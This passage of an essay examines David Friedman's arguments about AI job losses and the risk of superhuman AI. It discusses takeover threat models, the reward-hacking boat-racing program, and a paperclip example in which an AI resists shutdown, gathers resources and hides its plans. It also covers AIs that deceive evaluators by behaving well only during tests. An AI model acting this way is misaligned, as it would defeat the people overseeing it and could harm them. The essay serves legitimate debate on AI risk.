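Young workers may be the first affected. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level. This would fit with companies keeping their existing staff but not replacing people who leave.

Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are less reliable, because they depend on what companies say. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never filled, and it may include layoffs that companies blamed on AI because it was a more flattering explanation than weak sales. Such counts can also vary widely from month to month.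 In a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

Using its own model, Goldman estimated that the affected industries were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. At that rate, they would lose 1.3 million jobs over ten years, or less than 1% of current employment, a much slower decline than that of farming. Data centre construction had added an estimated 319,000 jobs above the normal trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

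Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, and that companies have historically waited for downturns to make this kind of layoff. A recession could therefore put many people out of work at once, when few employers are hiring. That adjustment would be much harder than the slow move out of farming.

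## The risk from superhuman AI and what could be done about it

Friedman's economic argument assumes that people own the machines and decide how to use them. He drops that assumption in the last part of his 2025 post, which he calls "The Gerbil Problem". Friedman recalls that when he compared future humans to gerbils in 2008, superhuman AI still looked like a problem for his children or grandchildren. Chatbots changed that because they appeared to have something close to human intelligence.

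Friedman reports that reasonable people fear AIs might, in the next few decades, become so much smarter than people that they could manipulate them and take control of the world. If nobody prevents this, and the AIs give human welfare too little weight, they might destroy humanity and use its atoms for something that matters more to them. This echoes Yudkowsky's saying that an AI need not hate you to use your atoms for something else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, compares this possibility to how humans wiped out woolly mammoths and moas while pursuing other things.

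Friedman gives no probability for his verdict of "might happen, might not". The computer scientist Cal Newport reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Friedman's phrase is consistent with that estimate, but also with 1% or 90%, which would justify very different precautions.

One of Friedman's reasons for doubt is the training-data argument. Another is that he does not know whether software would ever have purposes of its own. A third is that an LLM has nothing to learn world conquest from. He gave this reason in an older post, *Thoughts on AI Catastrophe*, which he wrote after ChatGPT appeared but before 2025.

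### Does a dangerous program need to be conscious?

Friedman says he does not understand how humans come to have consciousness, purpose and will, so he cannot tell whether advanced software will be a person or only a very advanced tool. In *Thoughts on AI Catastrophe* he calls it plausible, but not certain, that the human mind is an organic computer. When a reader asked what else it could be, he replied that people are too quick to assume that the alternatives they can think of are the only ones. He wanted to keep "it's something else and I don't know what" as a possibility.

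Another reader argued that the brain cannot be running anything like a program. A neuron can fire about 250 times a second and a person can say about seven syllables a second, which leaves time for only 36 steps per syllable. The reader thought that was too few for any useful program, even with many steps running in parallel. But AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, had only eight layers of adjustable numbers between the picture and the answer, each doing an enormous amount of arithmetic at once. The reader may still be right that brains differ greatly from digital computers, but the 36-step limit doesn't show that they do.

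The risk depends on whether a program could pursue a goal harmfully without being conscious. Very simple devices pursue goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told the World Economic Forum that a thermostat is an agent, since it measures the temperature and acts on it, and that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a human being.

Goals can also go wrong in very simple programs, and explaining how doesn't require a theory of consciousness. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

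A more capable program might resist its owners for equally ordinary reasons. Suppose a program runs a factory that can make 100 tonnes of paperclips in a year, and its goal is to make as many as possible. If there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off halfway through the year, its expected output is 90 tonnes, so preventing the shutdown is worth up to 10 tonnes of paperclips. The program could resist without fearing death, as long as it could work this out and had some way of acting on it.

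The same calculation favours acquiring resources and hiding the plan from the owners if they would object. Yudkowsky argued that nearly any goal leads to such behaviour. Bryan Caplan, the economist who gave ChatGPT a D, agreed with him on this point in an exchange on Econlib (2016).

The best argument for Friedman's side is about whether AIs have purposes, not whether they are conscious. A chess program plays to win but does nothing to stop anyone unplugging it, because its goal and its options are limited to the board. According to Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), AIs would need "desires, plans, and intentions" to take over. One of the blog's readers added that AIs will not have such motives unless people put them there, and expected smarter systems to misunderstand instructions less often.

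That is probably true, but understanding an instruction is different from having it as a goal. Understanding what its designers meant would not have made the boat program race any better, because its training rewarded points. Developers are also deliberately building AI systems with plans and intentions, because customers want agents that can carry out long tasks unsupervised. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) described a test in which such agents exploited loopholes in their instructions "like a genie".

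Friedman's uncertainty about consciousness is therefore a weak reason to think an AI is safe. What developers choose to build partly determines whether an AI has far-reaching goals.

### Learning to take over the world

*Thoughts on AI Catastrophe* argues that an LLM can work out what to say from a massive body of human speech, but has "no comparable body of data" on what people do when they want to take over the world.

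The word "comparable" is fair. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful, a tiny sample next to the billions of sentences from which an LLM learns grammar. There are no examples of anyone conquering the whole world.

But there is a lot of writing about smaller takeovers, including Julius Caesar's own account of conquering Gaul and Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay, pairs historical cases with thirteen ways superhuman AI could go wrong. One of its readers remarked that mere humans have carried out takeovers many times.

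A reader of Friedman's post pointed to another source, fictional characters who try to conquer the world. The reader thought that copying them would probably fail but would be very good at frightening people. Fictional villains are poor teachers because writers usually need them to lose. An AI that behaved like one might be imitating its training text rather than demonstrating its abilities.

The larger difficulty with Friedman's argument is that taking over takes several skills. It might involve persuading people, breaking into computers, making money and planning several moves ahead, and people have written plenty about each. The danger Friedman himself describes begins with manipulating people, and a record of what people say to one another is a good place to learn how.

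Programs can also learn to deceive without examples. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned only by playing against itself, and it bluffed because bluffing helped it win.

However, a program can't practise taking over the world the way Pluribus could practise poker, by playing an enormous number of hands. It might rehearse parts of a takeover, such as persuasion, but a failed attempt at a full takeover would put everyone on guard. Some of what it would need to know may also be impossible to predict. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses pinball to illustrate how tiny uncertainties grow until no amount of intelligence can forecast the ball's path. A commenter replied that good players keep the ball where they can still control it instead of forecasting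 its path.

Friedman's argument is thus strongest against a sudden, flawless seizure of power by a program that has only read about how to do it. It is much weaker against an AI that gains influence gradually, by doing work people have asked it to do, and learns from the results.

### Would it leave people alone?

Several readers of the 2025 post doubted that a superhuman AI would have any reason to harm people. One thought that machines a hundred times smarter would ignore us, as we ignore ants and flies. Someone, probably Friedman, replied that people do swat flies and sometimes poison ants, and that unless the AIs cared about our welfare, they could do us great damage while pursuing whatever they did care about.

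Other readers appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI's robot can make 100 machine parts or 50 meals, while a person can make one part or two meals. The AI gives up two parts for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a part. If the AI trades the person one part for each meal, both gain.

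Someone, again probably Friedman, asked how well comparative advantage works for gerbils. A reader answered that gerbils don't make deals and people do. This is a real difference, but the principle shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking what the other side has.

In the example, a person who cooks 20 meals a day saves the AI 20 parts. If the land that feeds and houses the person could instead power a robot for one more hour a day, the AI would get 100 parts from it. An AI that respected property would have to buy or rent the land, but one that didn't could seize it and gain 80 parts a day, minus its losses in the fight. The reader also mentioned that people might fight back and that destroying an organised workforce would waste something valuable. But people would be protected only while they could resist effectively or do some work at least as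 efficiently as the machines.

A reader of *Thoughts on AI Catastrophe* argued that an AI would keep people around as insurance, because they use very little energy, repair and reproduce themselves, and could switch the machines back on after a disaster. That seems right for as long as computers depend on human labour. Under the 2025 post, another reader asked how long it would be before AIs could run mines, power plants and data centres by themselves. Even before then, an AI that needed technicians might not need all eight billion people.

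### Restriction

In 2025, Friedman mentions two remedies, preventing superhuman AI and aligning it, but only as the conclusions of people worried about the risk. He does not say that he favours either.

Two of his readers were more definite than Friedman. One called the solutions in *Thoughts on AI Catastrophe* "pure fantasy", because interested parties can do AI research in secret and the potential rewards are enormous. Another, commenting on the later post, compared blocking progress to a cartel's attempt to keep prices up by limiting innovation. Friedman does not seem to have replied to the secrecy objection.

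Secrecy is harder than the first reader suggests, at least for now. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States has already used that bottleneck to restrict sales to China. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the requirement halves every year, it will take about 100 chips in ten years, and a small company could hide those. Controls on chips could delay secret training but would probably not prevent it indefinitely.

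The cartel comparison is also imperfect because a company that builds an AI it cannot control may be among the victims, whereas a firm that cheats on a cartel gets richer. That risk deters only companies that believe in it, though, and even they may build the AI if they expect a less careful rival to do so first.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for restriction in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). He writes that creating superhuman general-purpose AI would very probably be irreversible, and that governments could prevent it, although worldwide coordination would be difficult. In *Keep The Future Human* he opposes building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only two of the three could continue under careful management, including programs that answer questions but do not act.

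Under this proposal, developers would choose whether advanced software is a tool or a person, a question Friedman is uncertain about. If they agree not to build software that acts on its own, nobody has to predict whether it will acquire purposes. Aguirre claims only that tools, such as chainsaws, are not dangerous in the way a pet tiger is, not that they are safe.

In January 2026 Friedman invited questions for his *AMA* post, and a reader asked whether he had anything new to say about pausing or regulating AI, or whether *Future Imperfect* still held. The reader thought it 60% to 70% likely that either policy would do more harm than good, arguing that nobody could make governments obey a pause, so a pause would leave the most dangerous organisations with the technology and everyone else without it. This argument works against a pause that exempts governments, but it is weaker against a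 treaty that binds them and lets each inspect the others' chips.

Any answer Friedman has given to the question is hard to find, and none of the titles of his posts from the rest of that month mentions AI. Readers can't infer his answer from his libertarianism, because he found the case for central regulation unusually strong when he wrote about nanotechnology.

### Alignment

Friedman describes an aligned AI as one that gives human welfare "a considerable weight" in its plans. It is not obvious how much weight is enough, since people give considerable weight to a cat's welfare and still have it neutered.

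Getting any particular weight into the system is also difficult. Linch stresses in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* that developers cannot specify what such minds will want or verify what they will do, and can only shape them and hope the shaping holds. Tests are of limited help because a capable program with other aims has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. In the statement Newport quotes, Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superhuman AI.

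The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even successful alignment would not be enough. He draws on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being at someone else's mercy, so a slave with a kind master is still a slave. People who lived well because a superhuman AI chose to be kind would be in the same position. This is a serious objection to alignment as an ideal, though most people would presumably still prefer a kind master to extinction. Friedman already assumes the loss of freedom when he jokes about hoping that our new masters like pets.

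### Joining the machines

Friedman ends the 2025 post with Kurzweil's proposal that humans merge with machines. He introduces it as "one more possible future" and quotes the passage from his 2008 book without saying whether he still finds it promising.

One reader of *Thoughts on AI Catastrophe* was sure that the solution was Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. Its first implant, placed in a paralysed man in January 2024, let him move a computer cursor by thinking. That is valuable, but the implant sends commands out of the brain and does not move any of his reasoning onto a computer.

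The reader also expected people's values to drift and thought we would have to keep up or be left behind. If so, merging would not remove the alignment problem. Someone who did most of their thinking on a machine would need that part of their mind to keep caring about the same things as the rest.
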